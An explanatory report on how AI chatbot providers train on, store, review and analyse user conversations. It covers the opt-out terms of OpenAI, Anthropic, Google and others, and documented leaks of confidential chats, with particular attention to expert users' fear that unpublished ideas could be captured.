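# Training on user conversations and the trust of expert users

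## How does a conversation with a chatbot become training data?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, which is an enormous set of numbers called weights. A company trains the model by adjusting the weights on text until the program can continue almost any passage sensibly. The company that runs the chatbot, its provider, receives whatever users type, and many providers train later models on it. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, reviewed 28 policy documents from six large American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default. This default applies to consumer accounts, which are personal accounts, free or paid. Contracts for business accounts normally exclude training unless the customer agrees to it.

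For most people, training on conversations is a matter of privacy. They have told a chatbot about an illness or a debt and don't want the information to go further. Expert users, whose conversations contain valuable knowledge that is not yet public, also fear idea capture. An expert user might be a research mathematician with a partial proof or a chip engineer with a new layout. Idea capture happens when a provider, or users of its later models, gain the substance of an unpublished idea from the conversations of the person who had it. This fear has grown now that providers do research with their own models. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that a company can supply the tool a scientist uses to develop an idea, train on whatever the scientist's settings permit, and then use the new model as a researcher.

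Does the fear of idea capture keep experts away from these tools, or lead them to hold back their best material? Which of the providers' assurances could an outsider verify? The answers to both depend on what happens to a conversation after the user sends it.

### From the keyboard to the training set

Suppose a mathematician opens a personal account and keeps the default settings. She types in a draft lemma, a small result she needs for a larger proof, and asks the chatbot to find the gap in her argument. Her message goes to the provider's servers, where it becomes part of the prompt, the full text the model receives before it answers. The provider stores both sides of the exchange under her account so that she can come back to it.

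Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) then automatically score the conversation for signs of misuse such as fraud. A lemma will rarely be flagged, but false alarms happen, and a flag can affect how the chat is used. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lists safety flags in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* as a separate ground for using a chat, including to train the models that detect violations of its rules.

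A person may read the lemma too. King and colleagues found that Google's and OpenAI's policies both allow human review of chats, and Google asks users not to enter confidential information.

The provider then de-identifies the chat by removing names and other details that point to a person. The simplest way to start is to cut the link between the chat and the user's account. Anthropic cuts this link automatically before using a chat, and runs further tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* describes an effort to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible".

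OpenAI has also published a tool that does this kind of editing. Privacy Filter is a small model that reads a passage in one pass, labels each token (a word or piece of a word), and masks eight kinds of information: private persons, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and access keys. In the company's sample email, placeholders replace the sender's name, her phone number and a product's launch date, but the text still mentions the launch. On a standard benchmark, the tool caught about 98% of the personal details, and about 94% of what it masked was personal. OpenAI uses an adapted version in its own privacy work but doesn't specify whether that includes preparing chats for training. It warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

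De-identification under those eight headings would remove the mathematician's name and the date of the seminar where she plans to present the result. The lemma would survive word for word, because no heading covers a conjecture or a method. This isn't a fault in a tool built to protect privacy, but it nearly reverses an expert user's priorities, because it removes the authorship and keeps the idea. She may still be identifiable, since perhaps a dozen people in the world work on her problem, and King and colleagues note that models can infer personal facts from context. De-identification can also prevent her from having the text deleted. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks policy changes, OpenAI may keep content in its training sets after a deletion request if it had already de-identified that content and separated it from the account.

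Selection is the step least visible to outsiders. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes filtering out spam and other unwanted web pages and searching for duplicates, but gives no criteria for choosing among chats. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the material Anthropic may use includes the entire conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up on one reply can release the entire conversation for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. If the mathematician clicks it because she liked the formatting, the lemma can be used for training too.

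### What a model can learn from it

A conversation that reaches this stage can enter training in at least four ways, which differ in how much of the idea they preserve.

The simplest way to train on a conversation is to treat it as text to predict. The training program gives the model the conversation up to some point, has it assign a probability to each possible next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. For a text of tokens x₁ … xₙ, training lowers the sum over t of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁). OpenAI illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which a model completes at random early in training and sensibly later on. If the conversation contains a lemma, training on it makes the model very slightly more likely to follow the lemma's hypotheses with its conclusion.

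A provider can also train the model to imitate a good reply to the mathematician's request, using the request as the prompt. The reply may be the chatbot's own or one that a human trainer has improved. The calculation is the same, except that developers usually count only the errors on the reply. The model mostly learns how to handle similar requests, but if the reply contains her repaired proof, it is also trained to write that proof.

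A preference signal, such as a thumbs-up or a correction like "no, the bound fails when n = 2", is evidence that one reply was better than another. In the usual method, developers fit a separate scoring model r to many such comparisons, treating the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. A click alone gives the chatbot very little information about the lemma under discussion, but a specialist's written correction can give it a good deal if the provider uses the text as well as the preference it implies.

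Finally, the provider can turn a conversation into tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a problem and a way to check answers. The mathematician's lemma can serve as the problem ("prove this, or find a counterexample"), and proof-checking software can check the answers. In a coding session, the project's own tests can do this. The mathematician's argument doesn't have to enter the training set, because the model finds its own. But the hard part of research is often knowing which lemma to try to prove, and the task reveals that.

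The software developer Simon Willison asked in 2023 whether user inputs became raw pre-training text (the huge body of writing on which a model first learns to predict) or feedback for the later stage of fine-tuning. OpenAI now refers to "further training on the conversations people have with it", which does not specify either use.

### Why providers want expert conversations

Developers turn to chats partly because new web text is scarce. King and colleagues describe developers who have already scraped as much English text from the web as they can, while more and more sites block their crawlers, which gives them an incentive to collect data from their own customers. Chats also show what people want from a model, which the web does not. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lists better coding, analysis and reasoning, and more accurate detection of harmful content,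 as reasons for asking users for their conversations.

None of this singles out experts, but providers have good reason to value their chats. A model learns little from questions it already answers well. Experts tend to ask questions the model still gets wrong, and they notice the errors and often explain them. Published papers leave out most abandoned arguments, whereas a month of a mathematician's chats may include the failed attempts, why each one failed, and the step that finally worked. Providers also get material from human trainers and researchers, whom OpenAI lists among its sources, and expert users produce something similar in the course of their own work. The companies don't give a figure on their training pages for how much such chats improve a model.

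### Training, keeping, reading and counting

Users tend to confuse four things a provider can do with a conversation: train on it, store it, let people or programs read it, and analyse it in bulk with many others. Each can happen without the rest, so a promise about one doesn't cover the others.

Storing conversations is the easiest step to distinguish from training on them. In 2025, for example, a court order in the lawsuit brought by The New York Times required OpenAI to store consumer ChatGPT conversations indefinitely. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Stored text can be stolen, demanded by a court or read by a prying employee, and Willison treated such leaks from logs as a danger separate from training. Deleting a stored chat also does not remove its effect from a model already trained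 on it, though Anthropic promises to leave deleted chats out of future training.

Reading a conversation is the most direct way to capture its ideas, because a rival who understands a lemma on reading it can use it without training a model. Claims about reading also need the most careful wording. During the September 2026 dispute over a fluid-dynamics proof, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denied that anyone had accessed specific user data. It also admitted, without contradicting that denial, that the company could not rule out that de-identified data from two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

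Bulk analysis preserves less of any individual idea than other uses of conversations do. A provider sorts many conversations by topic and counts them to learn what people use the product for and where it disappoints them. It might find that questions about fluid flow doubled in the spring. Nobody could recover a lemma from that finding, but it might show the company which topics specialists have started working on.

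### Memory features and cut-off dates

Suppose the mathematician opens a new chat a week later and the chatbot mentions her lemma. This is almost certainly due to a memory feature rather than training. The provider's software saves notes from her earlier chats, or searches the chats themselves (retrieval), and pastes the relevant passages into the new prompt before her question. This doesn't change the model's weights. The software doesn't paste her notes into other people's prompts, and if she deletes both the notes and the old chats, it has nothing left to paste.

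King and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can draw on memories when it writes queries for outside search companies, so a remembered detail could leave OpenAI even if it is never used for training. OpenAI also puts the controls for memory and for the use of chats to improve models in separate menus, and switching off memory does not opt a user out of training.

Training, by contrast, happens in runs. A provider assembles data up to a cut-off date and trains on it for weeks or months, so a chat typed after the cut-off cannot affect the result. Later stages of training may use newer data than pre-training did, so a model may have been trained on conversations from after the date its company gives for its general knowledge. In September 2026, OpenAI told The New York Times that one mathematician's prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced its system, in a statement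 quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026). A cut-off would explain why OpenAI could rule out those prompts, but the statement did not cover older ones.

The delay can be long. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training, which is long enough for several generations of models. How much this matters to the mathematician depends on how long she takes to publish. If she publishes the lemma within a few weeks, it will probably be public before any model trained on her chat is released. If the lemma belongs to a proof that takes her three years, other people could be using models trained on her drafts before she finishes writing.

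## What do the companies' policies allow, and what does opting out stop?

Turning off training stops a provider from routinely using a person's new conversations to train its general models. The company can usually still store them, let staff read some of them, and train on those that the user has rated or a safety filter has flagged. The details differ by company, and few users open the documents that contain them. Two academic studies have compared those documents.

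### What two studies of the policies found

King and colleagues at Stanford studied the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links. Then they opened an account with each chatbot to collect any other documents linked from the sign-up screens and settings pages. OpenAI's terms made up six of the resulting 28 documents. For each company, the researchers asked whether it trains on what users type, what other personal data it collects for training, and what choice users have.

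The evidence that all six companies train on user conversations by default is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention AI training. It comes from a notice in the window of Amazon's Nova chatbot, under which the company may review and keep conversations to improve its services, including AI models.

For expert users, the rules on uploaded files matter most, because they usually share a draft paper with a chatbot by uploading it. Amazon, Google and OpenAI reserved the right to train on uploaded files, while Microsoft excluded the files' contents from training.

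OpenAI and Microsoft described a way to opt out, but the researchers found no clear route at Google or Meta. Their own summary table does list an opt-out for Google, probably the activity setting described below. They also concluded that every company appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, though their table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so as a general practice. They complained that companies often put important facts about training in help pages and FAQs rather than in the main privacy policy.

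The second study, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), is by Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble. He compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using policies, help pages and screenshots collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. He didn't try to audit what the companies do with the data, so his findings, like the Stanford group's, concern the companies' promises and settings.

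Christakis concludes that opting out is "rarely an absolute". Part of the problem is that companies use the word "improve" for several activities: training later models, adjusting a trained model's behaviour, building safety filters, and ordinary product analysis. A user can't tell from a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone" which of these it turns off. Christakis also found that no provider guarantees that its models will never reproduce what a consumer typed.

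Christakis then asked each of the five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a consumer chat would leak to other users. All five first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions. ChatGPT's answer rated the risk higher for a new named concept, an original framework or a unique empirical strategy, which are the kinds of ideas researchers contribute. DeepSeek's answer advised against typing any idea the user wouldn't want to see in a competitor's grant proposal. As Christakis himself says, chatbots are unreliable sources on their makers' data practices, so these answers show what a worried user is told but can't establish what happens to the data.

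### The terms as they stood in late 2026

Training on user conversations by default was still normal among the major chatbots at the end of September 2026, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). The table below gives each provider's terms and dates each row, because some rows are older than others. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic rest mostly on the companies' own help pages from the second half of 2026. Those for Google, xAI (the maker of Grok) and DeepSeek come mainly from Christakis's study, and those for Microsoft and Meta come from the Stanford group's reading of their terms in May 2025, so any of these five companies may have changed its terms since.

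The last row covers GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub that is separate from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. This row has the weakest support. It relies on two undated guides by outsiders, one from CodeCosts, a site about the cost of coding tools, and the other thingdone's *Opting Out of GitHub Copilot Model Training*.

| Provider | Training default, consumer accounts | Opt-out | Retention | Human review | Training default, business accounts | Source and date |
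|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On | A setting or a request through the privacy portal; history stays | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | For abuse, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, model improvement | Off | OpenAI, November–December 2026 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | On, with the choice shown at sign-up | A setting; history stays | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days; up to 2 years for flagged chats | For safety and, depending on settings, improvement | Off; consumer terms don't apply | Anthropic, July 2026; default and review from Christakis, February 2026; business terms from Anthropic, 2025 |
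| Google (Gemini) | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Turning off "Keep Activity", at the cost of saved history | 18 months unless the user picks 3 or 36; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Yes, after Google cuts the link to the account | Usually off | Christakis, February 2026; 18-month default and business terms from King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | On | Available | Periodic deletion | Not discussed in its policies | Usually off | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
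| Meta (Meta AI) | On | No clear route | As long as Meta considers necessary | Contract workers have read chats | Usually off | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| xAI (Grok) | On | One setting on X, another on grok.com | About 30 days for private chats, with exceptions | By authorised staff, for improvement, misuse and legal duties | Outside the study | Christakis, February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Policy allows training; default unclear | A stated right, but no clear path | No clear period for reviewed chats | By authorised staff when necessary | Outside the study | Christakis, February 2026 |
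| GitHub Copilot | On for Free, Pro and Pro+ | A setting; no lost features | No public promise to delete data collected earlier | No information | Off | CodeCosts and thingdone, undated |

"Usually off" in the business column reflects a general finding by the Stanford group about enterprise customers. They didn't report each company's contract separately.

### How Anthropic came to train on chats

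Claude's row reflects a policy that changed in September 2025. Until then, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless a user sent feedback or explicitly agreed, which Christakis describes as a significant selling point among people who cared about privacy. In August 2025 the company announced that it would ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether it could train on their chats. The change also covered its coding agent, Claude Code, when used through one of those plans.

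Anthropic promised more capable models and more accurate detection of scams and abuse, with fewer harmless chats flagged by mistake. It said keeping the data for five years would support model development and safety work. Anthropic kept the existing 30-day retention period for users who opted out of training.

Anthropic put the question to existing users in a pop-up window, and they eventually had to answer it to keep using Claude. Anthropic's announcement gives the deadline as 8 October 2025, while Christakis gives 28 September. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, but King and colleagues count it as a move to training by default. Both descriptions are fair, because users did see the question, but the switch was already on, so anyone who accepted the new terms without changing it agreed to training. The company's reasons explain why it wanted the data but not why the switch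 started on, which presumably reflects how few people would have turned it on themselves. Christakis does rank this opt-out among the more visible ones he studied.

He objects more to the link between training and storage. A user who agrees to help improve Claude also lets Anthropic store their conversations for much longer, in de-identified form, in its training systems. He recommends that companies separate the two decisions. Anthropic's users can override the five-year storage period for a conversation by deleting it.

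The new terms apply to "new or resumed" chats. If a mathematician had worked on a conjecture with Claude in 2024 and reopened that conversation a year later with the switch on, the new terms would have applied to it.

### What an opt-out leaves open

Suppose she typed her lemma in March and opted out in June. Whether the March conversation can still be used for training depends on the provider. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations after the opt-out, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) likewise reported that opting out doesn't change the status of earlier eligible chats. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* that turning off the setting keeps both earlier and later chats out of future training, though this doesn't cover training runs already in progress.

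At OpenAI, then, she would have to delete the March chat as well. Deletion takes up to 30 days, with exceptions for de-identified chats and for security or legal reasons. Deleting the chat may also not remove the draft she uploaded. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a file can be saved separately in the user's library, and that copy remains after the chat is deleted.

Feedback is another gap, and not only at OpenAI. Christakis found that xAI, too, may train on a whole conversation after a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whatever the user's setting, and that the warning appeared on a help page, not beside the opt-out switch. Anthropic says it stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and may use feedback to train models. Christakis advises Gemini users who want the strictest protection to send no feedback. Experts are probably more tempted than most people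 to press thumbs-down, because they can tell when an answer is wrong. Christakis recommends that a rating never override an opt-out or, failing that, that companies show an unavoidable warning first.

Users have the least control over the safety exception. Anthropic can train its safety models on a flagged chat even when the user has opted out of training, and it can keep the chat for up to two years and the numerical safety scores for up to seven. The stated purpose is narrow, but the exception affects some professions more than others. A lemma about prime numbers will hardly ever trigger a flag, while a virologist's questions about how a pathogen spreads, or a security researcher's about a flaw in a program, are more likely to.

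OpenAI limits the opt-out for users of its Daybreak programme, which gives qualified security practitioners fuller use of its models for defensive work. Under OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company may use content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account to improve its models even when the user has turned training off. OpenAI says it does this to protect against cyber misuse. The user's setting still applies outside those sessions. But a researcher who finds an unpublished vulnerability and uses Daybreak on a personal account to work on it can't opt that work out of training.

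Some gaps in the opt-out exist because certain features have separate settings. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one for whether the company may train on additional context from the environments it works in, and neither the main ChatGPT switch nor a request through the privacy portal changes it. Voice mode also has its own control. In September 2026 some people complained on the forum Hacker News that their ChatGPT switch had turned back on after an update or a change of plan. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, collected these reports. Nobody has confirmed them, several European users said their switch had stayed off, and OpenAI says it honours opt-outs.

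Opting out also only partly limits who may read a chat. OpenAI says its staff and contractors may look at content for four purposes: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving models. Opting out removes only the last. The company says it logs every access and limits access to people who need it. IBTimes UK reported in September 2026 that contractors on an OpenAI project called Lily were reviewing real ChatGPT conversations. They did not see usernames, but summaries from the memory feature could give them more context about the user.

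Google disconnects chats from the user's account before reviewers see them. It can keep those copies for up to three years, even if the user deletes her history. She cannot find out which of her conversations, if any, a reviewer has seen.

The policies are less clear about de-identified and aggregate uses. King and colleagues quote a clause in which OpenAI reserves the right to use de-identified data to analyse and improve its services and to conduct research. A similar clause in Anthropic's policy also mentions training. As quoted, neither clause has an exception for people who have opted out. Anthropic makes a more specific promise not to train on these people's chats. It is natural to rely on that promise, and it would be odd if a general clause overrode it, but an expert user has reason to want written confirmation that it doesn't.

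X, the social network through which many people use Grok, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its terms of service, as revised in January 2026, count prompts and outputs as user content and give X a licence to use that content "for any purpose", including training. According to Christakis, this appears to undercut the opt-out in X's settings. It is unclear whether the terms or the opt-out would prevail in a dispute.

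Users who opt out can also lose part of the product. ChatGPT keeps a user's history when she turns training off. In Gemini, one setting, "Keep Activity", controls both saved history and the use of chats for improvement. A researcher who turns it off can no longer return to last week's thread, and outside the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom she also loses features that draw on saved chats. Google still stores new conversations for up to 72 hours. Christakis points out that someone who uses a chatbot as a working notebook will feel some pressure to leave the setting on, and he treats OpenAI's arrangement as the benchmark.

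Temporary chats avoid several of these problems. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all offer a mode in which the provider does not train on the conversation. The user again loses the chat history, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If she saves a temporary ChatGPT conversation, it becomes an ordinary chat and her usual settings apply.

### Why a professor's own subscription can be worse than the university's

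According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off by default for Edu, Business and Enterprise. A professor who pays for ChatGPT Pro herself therefore has sharing on by default, even if her university offers ChatGPT Edu. A more expensive personal plan gives her more use of the models but doesn't change the default. The same holds at Anthropic, where Claude for Education falls under the commercial terms and the Pro and Max plans fall under the consumer terms.

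CodeCosts lists GitHub Copilot's Pro+ plan for individuals at $39 a month, with training on unless the developer opts out. A Business seat costs less, at $19 a month, and GitHub never trains on its data. The employer has a contract that the individual lacks. King and colleagues describe the result as a two-tiered system, in which business customers are protected by default and consumers have to ask for the same protection, if they can get it at all.

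The professor can narrow the gap by opting out, and many of her colleagues will have done so. She would still have to remember every separate switch, never rate an answer in a sensitive chat, and rely on the settings staying as she left them.

The university account also has drawbacks. The university can set its own rules for retention and access, which may serve its legal needs better than its researchers' needs. It can also decide to share data. For example, OpenAI lets organisations that use its programming interface share inputs, outputs and evaluation data for training, either for a single project or for the whole organisation, and the users may not be the ones who decide.

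According to thingdone, GitHub excludes the data of members of paying organisations from training, but only while they remain members. A postdoctoral researcher who moves on and keeps working on the same code from a personal account is then subject to the consumer default.

### Zero data retention, and what changed after September 2026

A business contract normally rules out training on the customer's conversations, but the provider still stores them for a while. Anthropic, for example, deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, though it can keep them longer to enforce its rules or comply with the law (*How long do you store my organization's data?*).

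Zero data retention is a contract term meant to eliminate this storage period. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that under this term, the company does not keep prompts or answers once it has processed a request, its staff cannot review them, and it does not train on them unless the customer agrees. Only eligible customers of the programming interface can get it, so the professor's personal subscription doesn't include it.

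OpenAI's promise has one standing exception, which has little effect on a scientist's work. US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its systems flag as such and has people review them.

Anthropic made a much larger exception in 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the company began to require 30-day retention of all prompts and answers for these models, including those sent through other companies' cloud services, and the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic explains on its list of models under such rules that some misuse only shows up across many requests. Someone planning an attack might ask twenty harmless-looking questions, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier ones will miss the pattern.

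That is a serious reason, but the rule meant that a customer could negotiate a guarantee, build its procedures around it, and then find that it didn't cover the newest models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, returns an error if an account with zero retention switched on calls a model that requires retention. A laboratory with strict confidentiality rules therefore had to accept 30 days of storage or stay with an older or rival model. Storage alone doesn't permit training, so the rule weakened protection against leaks and against people reading the conversations more than it weakened protection against a later model absorbing the customer's ideas.

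In August 2026, OpenAI sought to set itself apart by promising to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. It also previewed a system that looks for patterns of misuse across requests without letting OpenAI staff see the text. The customer either keeps the content on its own infrastructure or holds the encryption keys.

Anthropic changed its terms again in the autumn. On 9 November it added Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to its list. Two weeks later, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic had also rewritten its usage policy in October, but the *2026 Usage Policy update* (Anthropic, 2026) covers what people may do with Claude, such as whether they may run networks of fake accounts, and not what Anthropic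 may do with their chats.

OpenAI's help pages from November and December 2026 give the same training defaults as the August version, with training on for personal accounts and off for business ones. The Daybreak exception appears on the November page about data controls but not on the August page about training, though it may well be older than both pages. The one clear improvement that autumn was Anthropic's concession on storage, which went to enterprise customers.

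## How have confidential conversations leaked so far?

Most documented leaks came from causes other than training. Employees have pasted secrets into chatbots, faulty software has shown one user's data to another, companies have left databases open, hackers have stolen data, and people have published their own chats by accident. A court has also made OpenAI keep conversations that users thought they had deleted. The best-known suspicion of a leak through training came from an Amazon lawyer in early 2023, but her evidence was thin.

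### What employees pasted in

Samsung had let its engineers use ChatGPT to fix problems in source code, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. In April 2023 its semiconductor division found three cases in which engineers had given the chatbot sensitive material. Fortune (2023) reported that one employee uploaded confidential source code while asking for help with a faulty database, and that another shared an entire meeting so that ChatGPT could write the minutes.

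Everything the Samsung engineers entered reached OpenAI, but nobody has shown that it went any further. Asia News Network's *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* reported that it was unclear whether other ChatGPT users had received any of it. Samsung's memo to staff, which Carrier Management (2023) described, warned that data typed into such services is stored on outside servers, where Samsung would struggle to retrieve or delete it, and that the services might disclose it to other users. The data was on outside servers as soon as the engineers submitted it, but disclosure to other users would have required a software fault, a break-in or a model that had learned the code, and there is no public evidence of any of these.

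Samsung temporarily banned generative AI tools, though KED Global reported that its semiconductor division only restricted them. In a company survey that April, 65% of respondents said such services posed a security risk.

People still paste sensitive information into chatbots. ThreatCluster's *AI Data Leaks Expose Sensitive Information Across Major Platforms* (2026) cites a finding by Cyberhaven, a data-security company, that 39.7% of interactions with AI tools expose sensitive data. That figure presumably counts what people type in, whether or not it reaches an outsider. Cyberhaven also sells protection against such exposure, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure.

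### The Amazon lawyer's warning

In January 2023, Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* described a discussion on Amazon's internal Slack in which employees asked whether they could use ChatGPT at work. A senior company lawyer told them not to give it any confidential information, including code they were working on, because OpenAI might train a later version on what they typed. She added that she had "already seen instances where its output closely matches existing material".

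Taken literally, this describes what expert users fear. But she gave no example in the message, so nobody outside Amazon could compare the output with the material it supposedly matched. Amazon didn't respond to Business Insider's request for comment, and OpenAI's representative pointed to an FAQ page.

The timing also makes a leak less likely. ChatGPT had been public for at most about two months. For Amazon's secrets to reappear in its answers, employees would have had to type them in, and OpenAI would have had to select those chats, train on them and release the updated model in that time. That is possible but fast, and the lawyer wrote of training as something that might happen to a future version.

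ChatGPT could also have produced a close match to an internal document even if that document was never in its training data, because good answers to the same technical question tend to look alike and a great deal of material about AWS is public. One employee in the same Slack channel had given ChatGPT some of Amazon's interview questions for a coding job, and it solved several of them. Another said that a small internal group had found it very good at answering customer-support questions about AWS.

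To make a strong case, the lawyer would have needed to show that ChatGPT had reproduced a distinctive passage that had never been public, and that someone had typed that passage into ChatGPT before the training cut-off. She may have had more evidence than she included in her Slack message. But based on what is public, her warning is better evidence of how worried Amazon was than of what ChatGPT had learned.

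### Software faults and open databases

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and later explained the cause. The company kept some user information in a cache, a faster temporary store, to avoid querying its main database for every request. Its servers reached the cache through a pool of shared connections, each with one queue for requests and another for replies.

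When a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error, but occasionally the leftover data was of the expected type, and the software displayed it to the wrong person. A change OpenAI made to its servers at 1 a.m. that day had sharply increased the number of cancellations.

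OpenAI said the first message of a new conversation might also have been visible if both users were active at around the same time. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached anyone else. Even a conversation title could harm a mathematician if it names the conjecture she thinks she can disprove, and she often states the idea in her first message.

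Chat titles have also gone to advertising companies. A 2026 report called LeakyLM examined the trackers on chatbot websites, and a post by ndurner, also titled *LeakyLM*, reviewed its evidence. For ChatGPT and Claude, the trackers sent companies such as Google and Meta conversation URLs, page titles or topics, and identifiers such as email addresses or scrambled versions of them. ndurner argues that this is a privacy problem but not a leak of conversations in the ordinary sense, because it didn't let outsiders read the chats. The evidence was more serious for Grok and for some configurations of Perplexity, an AI search service. A class action has since accused OpenAI of unlawfully disclosing users' queries, which goes beyond the report's evidence on ChatGPT.

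In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek accidentally exposed whole conversations in a database that anyone could open without a password. Wiz, a cloud-security company, found it while checking DeepSeek's public web addresses. One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, including plain-text chats and secret access keys. An intruder could have taken full control of the database. Wiz says it only listed the contents before alerting DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz found the database within minutes, so someone less scrupulous could easily have found it first.

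A similar exposure at 302.ai, a third-party AI service, became public in October 2026. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that the research outlet Cybernews had found 17.6 million files in an exposed cloud storage bucket. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, and *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) also mentions business documents. Nobody has confirmed that anyone copied the files for malicious purposes.

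Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using an employee's work files and email. Organisations can label an email as confidential and set rules to keep Copilot from processing it. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, reported that a fault had Copilot summarising such emails from 21 January 2026 if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folders.

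Microsoft said that nobody had seen anything they weren't already authorized to see. By that account, the fault exposed less than DeepSeek's open database did. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this misses the purpose of the labels, since an organisation may want to keep certain text away from an AI system even when the employee asking the question is entitled to read it. The fault affected what Copilot read while answering and did not involve training, but it reached drafts, where people keep unfinished work, and lasted for weeks despite a rule written to prevent it.

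### Theft from the companies that run the models

The most systematic evidence comes from an experiment that the security company Dragos published in November 2026. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, wanted to find out which AI services leaked the prompts they received. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported sending about two million prompts containing planted secrets, which were access keys to empty AWS accounts, passwords, or unique web addresses. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that the team put each secret in only one prompt to one provider and controlled the systems it opened. If anyone tried a key, the team knew which prompt it had come from.

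The team ran the test from July to November and found attackers stealing data from three companies that host AI models. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, although the earliest breach dated from mid-July. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and tried some of the stolen keys within hours. The same companies were processing real customers' requests, and Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied those too.

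In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention. Moore said such a flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside the provider's systems. Even a provider that honours the flag has to read the prompt to answer it, and the attacker can copy the prompt then.

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that passes each request to the reseller offering the lowest price. Any reseller who switched on logging could read and keep customers' prompts. The resellers that Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried planted logins one at a time.

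Dragos also found that the systems of one unnamed Chinese AI laboratory visited the web addresses in more than half of the prompts it received, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported similar behaviour in a notice on 24 November. It said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them, including addresses from zero-retention requests. MiniMax said it had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached third parties. This is a plausible security measure, but it meant keeping data that customers had asked the provider not to keep. If an address was a private link to an unpublished draft, the software could also have opened the draft.

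OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many such companies, responded by removing three of them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the service also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, which are the access points for particular models at particular companies. It included some as a precaution, so not all 125 necessarily leaked. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Its announcement links to a notice from one hosting company, Together, about leaked prompts from June and July 2026.

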